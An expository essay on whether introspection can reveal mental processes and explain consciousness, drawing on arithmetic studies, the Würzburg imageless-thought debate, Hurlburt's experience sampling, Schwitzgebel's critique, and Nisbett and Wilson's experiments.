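# Introspection: whether it can reveal how thinking works and help to explain consciousness

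## What introspection is and what it could be asked to reveal

Introspection is a way of learning about one's own mind that nobody else can use. A person who notices that she is bored, or that a tune is running through her head, usually knows this without looking in a mirror or asking a friend. Philosophers from Descartes onwards treated such knowledge as unusually secure, and the first experimental psychologists, in the late nineteenth century, made introspection their main method. Psychologists gave up that method in the 1920s, after disputes that further introspection could not settle. Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, dates its return as a respectable subject to the early 2000s, by which time psychologists were studying it as one mental capacity among others.

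If you ask someone how she feels, how she worked out a restaurant bill and why she took her job, she will probably answer all three with the same ease. But different facts would make each answer true, and an outsider has a much better chance of finding out some of those facts than others.

### What counts as introspection

Philosophers disagree about how introspection works and whether it is one thing. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Introspection, What?*, argues that it is a shifting collection of processes that the mind recruits as opportunities arise. There is more agreement on the minimum conditions for a process to count as introspective. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), it must yield judgements about the mind, not directly about anything outside it. For example, I can learn by introspection that my arms feel crossed, but not that they are crossed.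 The process must also work only for one's own mind, and it must concern the present or the very recent past. Nobody can know by introspection alone that she was thinking about Montaigne on yesterday's walk, though she may know by introspection that she now has a vivid memory of doing so. People use the word more loosely in everyday speech, and will describe brooding over last month's break-up as introspective.

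The requirement that the process work only for one's own mind rules out some explanations people give of their own choices, including correct ones. Suppose a shopper explains why she bought a coat by reasoning that it was on sale and that people like bargains. A stranger could have reasoned the same way, so even if she is right, she has not introspected. If people then turn out to be bad at explaining their choices, introspection may be unreliable, or the causes of a choice may never have been among the things anyone introspects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves room for the second reading, which defends introspection's reliability by narrowing what it covers.

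Philosophers disagree about what introspection requires beyond the minimum. Many say it must be direct, so someone who sees a car twenty feet away and infers that she must be having a visual experience of a car has not introspected. Many also say it must detect a state that already existed. If someone silently says to herself that she is silently saying "haecceities of applesauce", she is right and knows it, but her remark made itself true rather than detecting an existing state. Some also require effort, meaning a special act of reflection rather than any monitoring the mind does constantly. Philosophers who think conscious experience consists in such monitoring reject this requirement.

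Cognitive scientists tend to start from metacognition, the mind's monitoring and control of its own processes. Sackur defines introspection as the explicit part of this monitoring, whose results a creature can express, though not necessarily in words. With a suitable task and rewards, experimenters can give macaque monkeys a way to signal whether they have the impression of seeing something, which is different from being able to detect it.

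### Five questions about one sum

Suppose that someone adds 17 and 26 in her head, says "43", and then faces questions about what just happened.

She could describe what the experience was like. Perhaps she heard an inner voice say the digits, or saw them stacked in a column and felt a slight strain while keeping the 3 in mind. She would be reporting current experience, or experience from a second or two earlier.

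She could also list the conscious steps she took: seven and six is thirteen, keep the three, carry the one, and so on. Someone else might have moved 3 from the 26 to the 17, making the problem 20 plus 23. People give such accounts readily. In *Give or Take*, a 2025 experiment on whether sentences can prime two-digit arithmetic, participants said they had retrieved the answer from memory for 63 per cent of the additions, counted for 24 per cent and transformed the numbers for about 10 per cent.

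She could also be asked why she used that method. She may say that carrying is quickest, or that school taught her to do it. But the real influences on her choice could include things she never thought of, such as having seen similar numbers a few minutes earlier.

Her account leaves out the underlying computation that took her from "seven and six" to "thirteen", and the format it used. She may have looked up a stored fact, stepped very fast along a mental number line, or gone by way of 7 plus 3. Her mind may have held the numbers as words, as something like a picture, or as bare quantities. "It just came" is compatible with all of these possibilities.

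Finally, a person doing a sum has no inkling of which neurons are involved or when, but recordings from inside the brain are starting to show this. Kalinova, Kerkova and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal order of activations and interactions during arithmetic calculations*, recorded from 1,518 channels inside the brains of 20 candidates for epilepsy surgery as they worked through sums such as 8 − 3 + 2, one symbol at a time. After the first number, which the patients only had to recognise, activity peaked in visual areas and then in the parietal lobe. After the later numbers, which required calculation, further peaks followed in sensorimotor and frontal areas. On a finer scale, Kutter, Boström and colleagues (2022), in *Neuronal codes for arithmetic rule processing in the human brain*, found single neurons with separate codes for addition and subtraction in the medial temporal lobe, a region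 important for memory. In one part of that region, different addition neurons were active at different times within a single sum. The University of Bonn compared this to a calculator whose plus key keeps changing its place.

### Products and processes

The gap before "thirteen" is an example of a general pattern. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, illustrate it with an example from the psychologist George Miller. A person asked for her mother's maiden name usually answers at once, but if asked how she came up with it, she can say little except that it came to her. The name is a product, a mental result that she can report, and the process is whatever search of memory produced it. Miller wrote in 1962 that "the result of thinking, not the process of thinking" appears spontaneously in consciousness.

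Nisbett and Wilson thought that Miller and others had concluded too quickly that people know the products of their minds and never the processes, although they went on to defend a similar conclusion themselves. The evidence in the earlier work came from perception and memory, which is weak support for a claim about judgement, choice and problem solving. People also cannot say how they recalled their mother's maiden name, but they answer fluently when asked why they like a friend. They may have some access to the process in the second case, or their answers may come from another source, and fluency alone does not show which.

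The sum also raises the difficulty that whether a person has access to "the process" depends on how finely the process is divided. "Thirteen" is the result of adding seven and six, but it is also a step in adding 17 and 26. She can describe the addition as a series of intermediate results, but she can't say what happened between one result and the next. Similarly, Sackur cites laboratory experiments on simpler tasks in which people could report on intermediate stages, including silent rehearsal in memory and the movement of attention while they searched a display. It is therefore too strong to say that people have no access to processes, at least at this level of detail, and the useful question is how detailed their access can be.

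### The problem of the independent check

Checking whether an introspective report is accurate requires independent evidence of what it describes. When people report what influenced a choice, an experimenter can often create that evidence by controlling the influence.

Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, did this for the choice between remembering an answer and working it out. Twenty-five students saw a long series of arithmetic problems, half of them multiplications and half using an invented operation, and had 850 milliseconds each time to press a button for "retrieve" or "calculate". A correct retrieval within the time limit earned 50 points, and a calculation earned 5. Some problems kept coming back, but students had to answer them on only two showings out of seven. On the other showings the screen went blank as soon as they had chosen, so the problems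 became familiar while their answers got little practice. If students chose "retrieve" because they had begun to recall the answer, they should have chosen it less often for these problems. Instead, their choices depended on how often they had seen the problem. This is evidence against the explanation a student might give for such a choice, "I could tell that I knew the answer". However, the experiment shows only what influenced choices over many trials, and any single choice might have had some other cause.

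The usual evidence for which computation someone used is time, since different procedures should take longer on different problems. Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, had 90 adults solve all 81 additions of two numbers from 1 to 9, six times each, and asked them in a separate session how they did it. The main analysis covered the 51 people who said that they retrieved practically every small sum from memory. When the two numbers were different and neither was above 4, these people took about 46 milliseconds longer for each unit by which the total grew. For most other sums up to 10, their times did not increase with the total. The researchers concluded that people solve the very smallest sums by counting unconsciously, so fast that they notice only the answer and think they remembered it.

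If so, sincere and confident reports about 3 plus 2 are wrong. But the check is disputed. Chen and Campbell (2017), in *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition*, found in the same data that people added 1 and 4 about 48 milliseconds faster than 2 and 3, although both sums should take five counts. They argued that an existing model of memory retrieval, in which similar number facts interfere with one another, predicts the times just as well. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, replied that Chen and Campbell's smooth trend resulted from leaving out sums to 9 and 10, and that the interference model wrongly predicts a rise among the other small sums too. A brain-imaging study, *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* (2023), reports that a parietal response to the size of very small sums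 grows stronger with age, and interprets this as a sign that counting becomes automatic instead of being replaced by memory retrieval.

The counting account covers only numbers up to 4, so it does not apply to 7 plus 6. For sums above 10, Uittenhove and colleagues cite an earlier study in which adults said they had used retrieval only 47 per cent of the time. Still, this is a normal scientific dispute. Both sides know what sort of data would count against them, and neither thinks that asking people again would help. Sackur says that when a person's account of her mental processes conflicts with the best model based on behaviour and the brain, cognitive scientists take the model as the truth.

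That rule fails for current experience, most clearly for pain. Doctors can measure heart rate, facial expression and brain activity, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no such measure is authoritative enough to override a patient's report that she is in pain. When a physiological marker and a report disagree, it is unclear which to believe, because researchers identify markers of pain largely by finding them in people who say they hurt. The evidence for a marker therefore depends on the same kind of report it would be used to correct. Still, one person's "seven out of ten" may not match another's, and memories of past pain are less trustworthy than reports of present pain.

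### How much authority a report deserves

A person's access to her own mind is infallible if she cannot be wrong when she judges by introspection that she is in some state. It is privileged if she is better placed than anyone else to know what state she is in, though she may still make mistakes. It is merely useful if her report carries information that an investigator can use, whether or not she knows better than an observer would.

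Descartes thought that even an all-powerful deceiver could not make him wrong about what he seemed to see and hear. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection*, almost all philosophers and psychologists now reject the idea that introspection is infallible. In a well-known counterexample by the philosopher Paul Churchland, torturers press a hot iron to a spy's back nineteen times and then secretly switch to an ice cube. The spy expects the iron and judges for a moment that he is in pain. The counterexample is weaker than it looks, because a defender of infallibility can reply that the spy did feel pain for that moment, and nothing in the story settles whether he did. This lack of an independent check is a problem for critics of introspection as well as its defenders.

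The spy need not be right. Some philosophers, including Richard Rorty, have held that certain reports about one's own mind are incorrigible, meaning that nobody else could ever show them to be false, but such a report could still be false. Even perfectly accurate reports could be incomplete. The philosopher David Armstrong described a lorry driver who "comes to" after miles of competent night driving and realises that he had no awareness of what he was doing. The driver was in no position to report whatever had been going on in his mind.

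It is easier to defend the claim that people have privileged but fallible knowledge of their own minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, developing an image from the philosopher Crispin Wright, compares such a person to someone whose turn it is with a kaleidoscope. She is the best person to ask which colour dominates, but she might be colour-blind without knowing it. If she says that the pattern has eight-fold symmetry, a bystander who knows how the toy works may know that the symmetry is six-fold. Her advantage differs from question to question. The woman adding 17 and 26 may likewise be the best authority on whether she heard the digits or saw them, fairly reliable about the steps she took, and no better than a stranger at saying what made her choose to carry.

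### Two uses for introspection

The phenomenal character of an experience is what it is like for the person who has it. The smell of a banana has a phenomenal character, and so does the look of red, which would be hard or impossible to convey to someone blind from birth. Saying "carry the one" silently to oneself also seems to have a phenomenal character, though a fainter one.

A mechanism, by contrast, is the set of organised parts and operations that produces a mental result, whether one describes it as a computation or as brain activity. Introspection might reveal mechanisms without helping to explain consciousness, or the reverse. If the woman reports that she heard the digits and did not see them, she may have told us nothing about how she arrived at "thirteen". But a theory of consciousness has to explain the difference between hearing digits in the head and seeing them there, and without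 reports like hers nobody would know that the difference existed. Even an investigator who withholds judgement on whether the reports are true, as in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's heterophenomenology, needs them as data. Conversely, she might list every step of her addition correctly, and a psychologist might confirm the list, without either of them coming closer to explaining why the steps felt like anything.

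Mistakes also affect the two uses differently. If someone is wrong about how her thinking works, a psychologist may be able to correct her account by timing her responses. If she misdescribes the experience itself, a theory that fits her description will explain something that never happened, and there is currently no agreed way to detect the error.

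## What trained observers and random sampling of experience have found

### Comte's objection and three answers

In 1830, before psychologists had laboratories, the French philosopher Auguste Comte argued that no one could observe their own thinking. He wrote that "the thinker cannot divide himself into two", with one half reasoning while the other half watches. He reasoned that the observing organ and the observed organ are the same, so nothing is left to do the observing. A milder objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that observing a thought may change it. A woman adding 17 and 26 may be able to watch herself do it, but watching may change how she does it, because monitoring every step may lead her to take steps she would normally skip.

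The American psychologist William James conceded that people cannot introspect on a thought while they are having it, and recommended looking back immediately afterwards. Someone doing a sum, for example, would finish it before asking herself how she did it. This keeps introspection from interfering with the sum, but her report depends on a few seconds of memory, and she can't recall a step she never noticed.

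The philosopher Franz Brentano distinguished between observing one's mind and merely perceiving it. Observing a mental process means giving it full attention in order to get it right, and Brentano agreed that this disturbs the process. Someone who tries to study his own rage finds that it has already cooled. But Brentano thought that people are also aware of their minds incidentally, while they attend to something else. A man who is furious with his brother attends to his brother and still knows that he is furious. This awareness does not disturb his anger because it takes no attention. Brentano admitted that it gives less detail than observation would, so he wanted psychologists to combine it with memory.

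Wilhelm Wundt, who founded the Leipzig laboratory where many of the first experimental psychologists trained, distrusted introspection that relied on memory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he complained that remembering a mental process cannot reveal anything the person missed the first time, and that association may add things to the memory that were not part of the original process. He preferred to observe mental processes as they happen, and to limit the method to simple ones such as seeing red, which he said is more or less the same whether or not one is introspecting. For complex thought he recommended indirect evidence, such as language, myth, custom and the development of children and animals. Some younger psychologists soon rejected Wundt's limit on introspection, which excluded most thinking.

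### What the early laboratories agreed on

The early laboratories had most success with sensation. They measured the faintest light or sound an observer could notice, and the smallest difference between two stimuli that an observer could detect, called the just noticeable difference. This difference is roughly a fixed proportion of the stimulus. Someone who can only just tell 100 grams from 102 will need a difference of about 20 grams at 1,000 grams.

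Gustav Fechner, a physicist who helped to found the field, turned this into a law about experience by assuming that every just noticeable step adds the same amount to the sensation. If each step is 2 per cent, it takes about 35 steps to get from 100 grams to 200 and another 35 to get from 200 to 400, so each doubling of the weight adds the same amount of felt heaviness. In symbols, S = k log(I/I₀), where S is the strength of the sensation, I is the intensity of the stimulus, I₀ is the faintest intensity the person can detect, and k is a constant that depends on the sense.

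Psychologists also agreed that experiences of colour vary along three dimensions: hue, saturation and lightness. They could arrange all the colours people see in a three-dimensional figure, the colour solid, and observers in different laboratories produced much the same figure.

It probably helped that these reports were easy to check against something outside the observer. An experimenter knows which weight is heavier, and can show the same coloured papers to someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is often little difference between asking people whether they experience a flash and asking them whether the light flashed. Fechner's law goes further than such checks allow, because it implies that the step from 100 grams to 102 feels as big as the step from 1,000 to 1,020, and the weighing does not show this.

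Early introspective psychologists relied on training. Wundt reportedly did not trust observers with fewer than 50,000 practice trials, and Edward Titchener, the leading introspective psychologist in the United States, wrote a 1,600-page training manual. Titchener often warned his students against the "stimulus error", which is describing an object when they meant to describe their experience of it. Schwitzgebel worked through some of Titchener's exercises a century later and often made this error. He would start by reporting that his experience was green and, as the task grew monotonous, slip into reporting that the object was green.

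Even highly trained observers disagreed. Wundt thought that feelings vary from pleasant to unpleasant, from excited to calm and from tense to relaxed, while Titchener could find only the pleasant and the unpleasant. Observers also disagreed about what happens to an experience when one attends to it, and their best-known unresolved dispute was about thinking.

### The dispute over imageless thought

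Aristotle held that people cannot think without images, and most psychologists in 1900 agreed, if words heard in the head counted as images. In 1901 the psychologists Mayer and Orth, at the University of Würzburg, tried to find out what happens when one word brings another to mind. They called out words to four observers, including each other, and collected 1,224 spoken responses. After each response the observer described everything he had experienced since hearing the word. Usually he reported an image, a feeling or nothing at all, but sometimes he reported something that fitted none of the usual categories. When Orth heard "mustard", he had what he thought might be a memory of a familiar expression, with no words or picture, and then he said "grain". Mayer and Orth called these experiences *Bewusstseinslagen*, roughly "states of consciousness".

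In the same year their colleague Karl Marbe looked for the experience that makes something a judgement. He asked observers to lift two weights and turn over the heavier, to sing back the note of a tuning fork, and to answer simple sums. He counted these responses as judgements because they could be right or wrong. His observers, who were professors, instructors and graduate students, reported images, sensations, doubts and hesitations, but they found no experience that regularly came with judging and distinguished it. They could tell which weight was heavier but noticed almost nothing about how they had decided.

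Henry Watt, another member of the group, tried to improve the method by dividing the task into stages. He showed observers a printed noun and asked for a related word of a particular kind, such as a broader category or a part of the thing named, and timed the reply with a clock accurate to thousandths of a second. He then repeated the experiment, asking observers to concentrate on one of four stages: preparing for the word, seeing it, searching for a reply, or the reply coming to mind. This made their reports fuller and suggested to Watt that the preparation was largely responsible for the reply. Once an observer had accepted the task, a suitable word usually came without his thinking of the instruction again.

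Narziss Ach reached a similar conclusion in 1905. If you have agreed to add and then see a 6 above a 2, "eight" comes to mind, but if you have agreed to subtract, "four" does. The numbers are the same, so past associations between them cannot explain the difference. Ach said that the instruction sets up a "determining tendency", which guides later thoughts but need not appear among them. His observers waited until each trial ended before describing it, as James had recommended, and Ach then questioned them for several minutes. They often reported knowing something all at once, with no image that contained it. When reading quickly, for example, a person understands the word "bell" without picturing a bell or hearing one. Ach proposed that the word partly rouses many associated ideas, and that people experience this partial arousal as knowing what the word means.

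Much of what the Würzburg psychologists found supports Miller's later claim that people are aware of the products of their thinking but not of the processes, though the group is usually remembered for claiming that there are thoughts without images. August Messer, who extended Watt's experiments, concluded that a large part of thinking is unconscious. These psychologists trusted introspection more than almost anyone has since, so they had little reason to exaggerate how much it missed.

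The dispute grew bitter in 1907, when Karl Bühler gave his observers harder things to think about. He read them aphorisms by Nietzsche and asked them questions such as whether thought can grasp the nature of thought. They answered yes or no and then described how they had reached the answer. Oswald Külpe, the head of the laboratory, took six seconds to answer yes to the question about thought. He said that he had remembered an objection by Hegel to Kant, and had known exactly what it was about, before any words came to him. Wundt called such experiments a sham. He objected that the observer could not prepare for a surprising question, that nobody could repeat the thought under controlled conditions, and that the observer had to think hard and watch himself at the same time, which Comte had said was impossible.

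Titchener believed in introspecting on thought, and he admired Watt's and Ach's work more than Bühler's, but he doubted that any part of thought was imageless. He said that his own thinking was full of images, many of them odd. The word "meaning", for instance, gave him a picture of the blue-grey tip of a kind of scoop digging into dark, soft material. When observers in his laboratory at Cornell tried similar tasks, they reported sensations and images, including faint sensations of muscular strain, where the Würzburg observers had reported none. Titchener concluded that the Würzburg psychologists had stopped their analysis too early. He also accused them of a form of the stimulus error, because an observer who says "I was thinking of Hegel's objection" has said what his thought was about without describing the experience of thinking it.

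Titchener's image of a scoop does not settle much, since a person can have an image while thinking without using it to think. A picture of a scoop does not itself mean "meaning", and the same picture could have accompanied a thought about gardening. The Würzburg reports of thought without images were also inconclusive, because an observer who reported no image may have missed a faint one. Titchener could say that Külpe had overlooked his images, and Külpe could say that Titchener's students had produced theirs by looking for them. Expertise could not resolve the dispute, since both sides had expert observers. The observers were also reporting on different people's thoughts on different occasions, and neither side had an independent sign of an image that could show whose observers were mistaken.

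Psychologists could agree on how to describe an experience and still disagree about how to classify it. The American psychologist James Angell, who was defending the role of images in thought, said that when he understood a sentence he had a "tingling sense of irradiating meaning" along with fragments of heard words. The British philosopher G. F. Stout replied that this was exactly what he meant by imageless thought. More careful introspection by Angell would not have settled the dispute, which was about whether a tingling sense of meaning should count as an image.

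Behaviourists took such deadlocks as proof that introspection was hopeless. Russell Hurlburt, an American psychologist who has spent decades collecting reports of experience, has argued instead that observers on the two sides described similar experiences and that the laboratories mainly disagreed about how to interpret them. This is plausible for Angell and Stout, but harder to believe of Külpe and Titchener's students, who gave conflicting reports about whether images were present.

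### Sampling experience at random moments

Hurlburt designed his method, Descriptive Experience Sampling, to capture ordinary experience before the person begins to examine it. In *Investigating Pristine Inner Experience*, Hurlburt and Heavey (2015) say they study what people directly apprehend in their everyday surroundings, such as tickles, feelings, words they say in their heads and things they see in imagination. They call this experience "pristine", meaning that nobody has yet asked the person to reflect on it.

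A participant carries a beeper as she goes about her day. It sounds through an earphone at random intervals, typically about six times in a day of sampling. At each beep, she tries to hold on to whatever was in her experience at the last moment before it, and immediately writes a few notes. She does not answer a list of questions or estimate how often she has had that kind of experience. Within about a day, the investigators interview her for around an hour about the moments she sampled.

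The interviewer keeps asking what, if anything, was in the participant's experience at the moment of the beep. If she says "I was thinking that I should call my sister", he asks what the thinking was like. He doesn't ask which words she used, because that would assume there were words. He also asks whether she is describing the moment itself or something she worked out afterwards. In early interviews people tend to explain themselves, generalise ("I always talk to myself when I drive") and wander from the moment. They get better at keeping to it over several days of sampling, and Hurlburt treats the first day mainly as training.

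Hurlburt's beeper procedure uses James's immediate retrospection, with an important improvement. A laboratory observer who plans to report on a thought has to stop himself from introspecting while he has it, which is difficult. A person with a beeper doesn't need this restraint because she doesn't know when the moment will come. The interview loses some of this advantage because it takes place hours later and the interviewer can unintentionally suggest an answer. Other researchers use a related technique, the elicitation interview, to help people recall how they made a decision, and a few have run Hurlburt's procedure with the participant lying in a brain scanner.

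Hurlburt and his colleague Christopher Heavey sampled ten moments from each of 30 students and found inner speech in about a quarter of the moments. The share varied widely between students, from none of the samples for some to three-quarters for one. With only ten moments per person, these individual figures are rough, but chance alone is unlikely to produce such a wide range.

These frequencies are much lower than most people expect. In *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics*, Hurlburt, Heavey and colleagues compared questionnaires about inner experience with beeper sampling and found that the questionnaires gave frequencies two to four times as high. They call the two sets of estimates irreconcilable. Both methods could be wrong, but there is good reason to suspect the questionnaires. A person who wonders how often she talks to herself is likely to ask the question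 in words, and so to find inner speech whenever she checks. Her answer also depends on her memory of thousands of ordinary moments that she had no reason to remember.

Sampling may miss some inner speech. A half-formed phrase could disappear before the participant picks up her pen, or she could lose confidence in it when an interviewer questions her. Hurlburt tested his own confidence in the method by working with Schwitzgebel, a sceptic about introspection. Their 2007 book reports their joint interviews with a young woman, Melanie, about the experiences she noted when a beeper sounded. They often disagreed about how much of her account to believe.

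Random sampling has also produced reports of imageless thought, which Hurlburt calls unsymbolised thinking. In roughly a quarter of sampled moments, people report a definite thought with no words, pictures or other symbols. A woman might be wondering whether a friend will arrive in his car or his truck, without saying this to herself or picturing either vehicle. Hurlburt says that many participants reported such thoughts even though they had begun by believing that all thinking takes place in words. This makes it less likely that they were simply repeating their own theory, as Titchener might have suspected. It does not answer his other objection, because a participant who reports no words may still have missed them.

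### Errors about current experience

Hurlburt blames most mistakes on generalising and thinks that people can describe single moments well with help. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that people also make large mistakes about the experience they are having right now, even when they are calm, careful and unhurried. He thinks a science of the mind needs introspection, but he calls it "faulty, untrustworthy, and misleading" about basic features of experience as well as subtle ones.

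His clearest example is vision. If you look at your desk, you will probably think you see a fairly large area of it clearly at once. You can test this by holding a playing card you haven't looked at out to one side at arm's length, then moving it slowly inwards while looking straight ahead. Most people are surprised by how near the centre the card must come before they can tell a jack from a queen. The eye picks up fine detail only in a region one or two degrees across, about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length.

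Dennett's card trick shows how little people can discriminate away from the centre of their vision. It does not directly show what they experience there, because the mind might fill in detail that the eye does not supply. Schwitzgebel's main evidence comes from people who learn to attend to the edge of their vision without looking at it. Most of those he has spoken to change their minds and decide that only a tiny, moving area was ever clear. He thinks they were wrong at first because they moved their eyes to each thing they asked about. A stapler and a pen each looked clear when they checked it, so they concluded that both had been clear at the same time. If their second opinion is the mistaken one, then careful reflection has led them into error, which also supports his case.

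In *Introspective Insecurity*, the philosopher Tim Bayne replies that this example depends on trusting introspection. He distinguishes between a general belief about one's visual field, built up from many glances, and a direct judgement about the card just off centre. People are wrong about the first, and they discover this by making the second, which Bayne thinks is accurate. This distinction explains well how people correct the error, but it defends ordinary introspection less well, because someone who says "the whole desk looks sharp to me now" believes she is describing her present experience. If her judgement does not count as introspection, then people often cannot tell when they are introspecting.

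Schwitzgebel also discusses emotion, a different kind of case because people mostly don't know what to say about it. He asks whether joy always feels the same at its core or is sometimes a thrill in the chest and sometimes a kind of expansiveness, whether your present mood is located anywhere, and whether there is anything to it besides bodily sensations. People who have had emotions all their lives find these questions hard, though they could answer equally basic questions about a car. They can also be wrong about simpler matters, such as whether they are angry. Schwitzgebel says that his wife sometimes tells him he is angry about having to do the dishes, and that he looks for the anger in good faith, doesn't find it, and turns out to be wrong.

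Schwitzgebel's anecdote is weaker evidence than the questions, because he and his wife may both be right. He may be angry in the sense that he is scowling and ready to snap, yet not feel angry. He finds it hard to believe that this covers every such case, but he has no way to show which cases it covers.

Bayne suggests that some of the questions may have no clear answer. Everyday language divides emotions into boredom, anxiety, irritation and so on, but the feelings themselves may blend into one another. Someone who cannot say which of these she feels may be well aware of a mixture for which she has no word. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy adds that some experiences, such as mental images, keep changing, and that people may be describing the changes correctly. If you picture the front of your house to plan repairs, your image may differ from the one you would have if you were thinking of selling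 it, and if you picture it for no purpose, it may drift from one version to another. Two people who give different descriptions, or one person who gives two, could be right each time.

Uriah Kriegel and Anna Giustina make a more radical reply. They distinguish between judging that an experience has some feature and simply being aware of the experience, and they say that Schwitzgebel's examples cast doubt only on the judging. De Vlieger and Giustina, in *Introspection of Emotions*, similarly argue that knowledge of one's emotions begins with a "primitive" stage of introspection, in which a person has not yet classified what she feels as anger or anything else. There may well be such a stage, and it would explain how someone can struggle to find the right word for a feeling and then recognise it when she hears it. But nobody can report an experience without classifying it in some way, so a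 psychologist who relies on reports still has to deal with the errors Schwitzgebel describes.

### Whether people differ in their experience or only in their descriptions

Schwitzgebel's third example is a modern version of the Würzburg dispute. In 2002, professional philosophers of mind at a summer seminar in Santa Cruz, California, spent a week discussing whether thinking has a phenomenal character of its own, beyond the images and feelings that come with it. When you think of the Prince of Wales, for example, is there anything in your experience besides a picture or some words? The participants could examine their own thoughts throughout the week, but at the end 17 said that thinking has its own phenomenal character and 8 said that it does not. If one side was wrong, its members had either failed to notice something they experience constantly or invented a category of experience.

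Perhaps both sides were right about themselves. Hurlburt's samples suggest that people differ a great deal in how often they think in words. Because such differences may be real, psychologists who study mental imagery have tried to check people's questionnaire answers against their performance. But Schwitzgebel doubts that people differ as deeply as their descriptions do. Human feet, for comparison, vary in shape but all have bones at the heel and skin on the outside. If some philosophers had an entire kind of experience that others lacked, they would probably reason or behave differently, and there is no sign that they do. Bayne, who rejects most of Schwitzgebel's conclusions, agrees with him here.

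Schwitzgebel also considers whether people's experiences differ only while they introspect, because introspecting strengthens the experience in some people and weakens it in others. All the reports would then be accurate, but introspection would reveal little about experience at other times, which is most of the time. Another awkward consequence is that people who change their minds about their visual field would have been right both times, and mistaken only in thinking that their first report was wrong.

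Bayne thinks it more likely that the philosophers were using words differently. Some apply "phenomenal character" only to things that resemble sensations, while others apply it to anything that affects what one's mental life is like. In that case they could have had the same experiences, described them correctly and still split 17 to 8. The exchange between Angell and Stout shows that this can happen. Schwitzgebel replies that he stops being tempted to treat the dispute as verbal when he tries the exercise himself, because he finds it hard to tell whether his experience includes anything besides the imagery. A vote at the end of a seminar cannot decide between these explanations. It would have been more informative to ask each philosopher to describe several particular thoughts without using the disputed term, and then to see whether the descriptions still fell into two groups.

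*Naive Introspection in the Philosophy of Perception* (*Naive Introspection in the Philosophy of Perception* (2021)) makes a broader complaint about philosophers' methods.

Early experimental psychologists worried about how to collect reports of experience. The same worries apply to philosophers who consult their own experience today, though these philosophers mostly don't acknowledge them.

### How far the errors generalise

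Even if Schwitzgebel is right about all his examples, his general conclusion doesn't follow from them alone. Bayne and the philosopher Maja Spener point out that some introspective questions are easy. If you look at a ripe tomato in good light and judge that you are having an experience of red, you are very unlikely to be wrong. Schwitzgebel accepts this, but says that judging introspection only by pains and bright colours would bias the result in its favour. Bayne answers that judging it only by peripheral vision and moods would bias the result against it.

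Schwitzgebel argues that people feel sure of their answers to even hard questions about their own experience because nobody corrects them. Someone can misjudge the clarity of her peripheral vision all her life without the kind of stumble that follows from misjudging the distance to a kerb. This explains her confidence well, but it does not show how often she is mistaken.

We can't tell how widespread introspective errors are without knowing what makes a question hard to answer by introspection. Bayne tentatively proposes that introspection is more secure when an ordinary judgement about the world supports it. Someone who judges that she is having an experience of red can usually also judge that there is something red in front of her, and in most conditions the two judgements are either both right or both wrong. She has no such supporting judgement when she asks whether her thought had a phenomenal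 character of its own. The proposal fits the history fairly well, since researchers in the early laboratories agreed about weights and colours but could not agree about feeling and thought. Pain is harder for it to explain, because people seem to be good at telling that they are in severe pain, even when they can find nothing wrong with the part that hurts.

Spener has looked for evidence of accurate introspection in everyday skills that seem to depend on it. When people succeed at these skills, that suggests their introspection was accurate. For example, someone focusing binoculars on birds turns the wheel until her view stops looking blurred. If the binoculars regularly end up in focus, she is probably good at noticing blur. Blur is a useful example because she does not take the birds themselves to be blurred, which helps answer the objection that she is attending to the birds and not to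 her experience of them.

Spener's 2024 book on introspection also goes back to Comte's objection and to the distinction between observing one's mind and perceiving it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she sees serious problems in using introspective reports to study consciousness but is less pessimistic than the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine, who would drop the term "consciousness" from science. Like Schwitzgebel, Spener thinks that people introspect in more than one way, although her view leaves room for several processes that are specifically introspective. If people do introspect in more than one way, success with the binoculars is evidence about noticing blur and perhaps about little else. No everyday skill seems to depend on a person being right about whether she thinks without images.

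## Experiments that vary an influence and then ask people what influenced them

Nobody can check whether someone carrying Hurlburt's beeper really had a thought without words, but an experimenter can more easily check people's explanations of their own behaviour by supplying one of the causes. The experimenter gives some people a hint, a distraction or a phrase to memorise, and gives others nothing. If the two groups then behave differently, what the first group received made a difference, and the experimenter can ask that group what influenced them.

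In a 1977 paper, the social psychologists Nisbett and Wilson used studies of this kind to argue for three conclusions. The first is that people often cannot say accurately how a particular stimulus affected a judgement or choice. Sometimes they do not know that the stimulus was there, that their response changed, or that they made an inference. The second is that people who explain such effects may be judging how plausible it is that this kind of stimulus would cause this kind of response, as they would when explaining somebody else's behaviour, rather than remembering what went on in their minds. The third is that people are sometimes right, but only because a general belief about causes happens to fit the case. This is the boldest conclusion, because it means that even a correct explanation is not evidence of introspection.

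### Influences that people missed

In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a cluttered laboratory and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People easily found some solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension lead, but most did not think of the one that interested Maier, tying a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum. After several minutes he casually set a cord moving as he walked past. People then typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When he asked how they got the idea, they said things like "It just dawned on me", and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord.

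That third may have remembered the hint's effect, or they may have inferred that it had one. Another of Maier's results favours the second possibility. He sometimes twirled a weight on a cord, which did not help anyone solve the problem. Everyone who saw this useless hint before the real one said that the useless one had helped and the real one had not. A weight on a cord resembles the solution more closely than a swaying cord does, so it makes a more plausible cause.

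Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help a stranger when others are present. For example, the more people who overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure in another room, the less likely any one of them was to help. Latané and Darley asked participants subtly, directly, tactfully and bluntly whether the other people had influenced them, and the participants kept saying that they had not. Nisbett and Wilson admit that people might be strongly motivated to deny that something so trivial had stopped them from helping.

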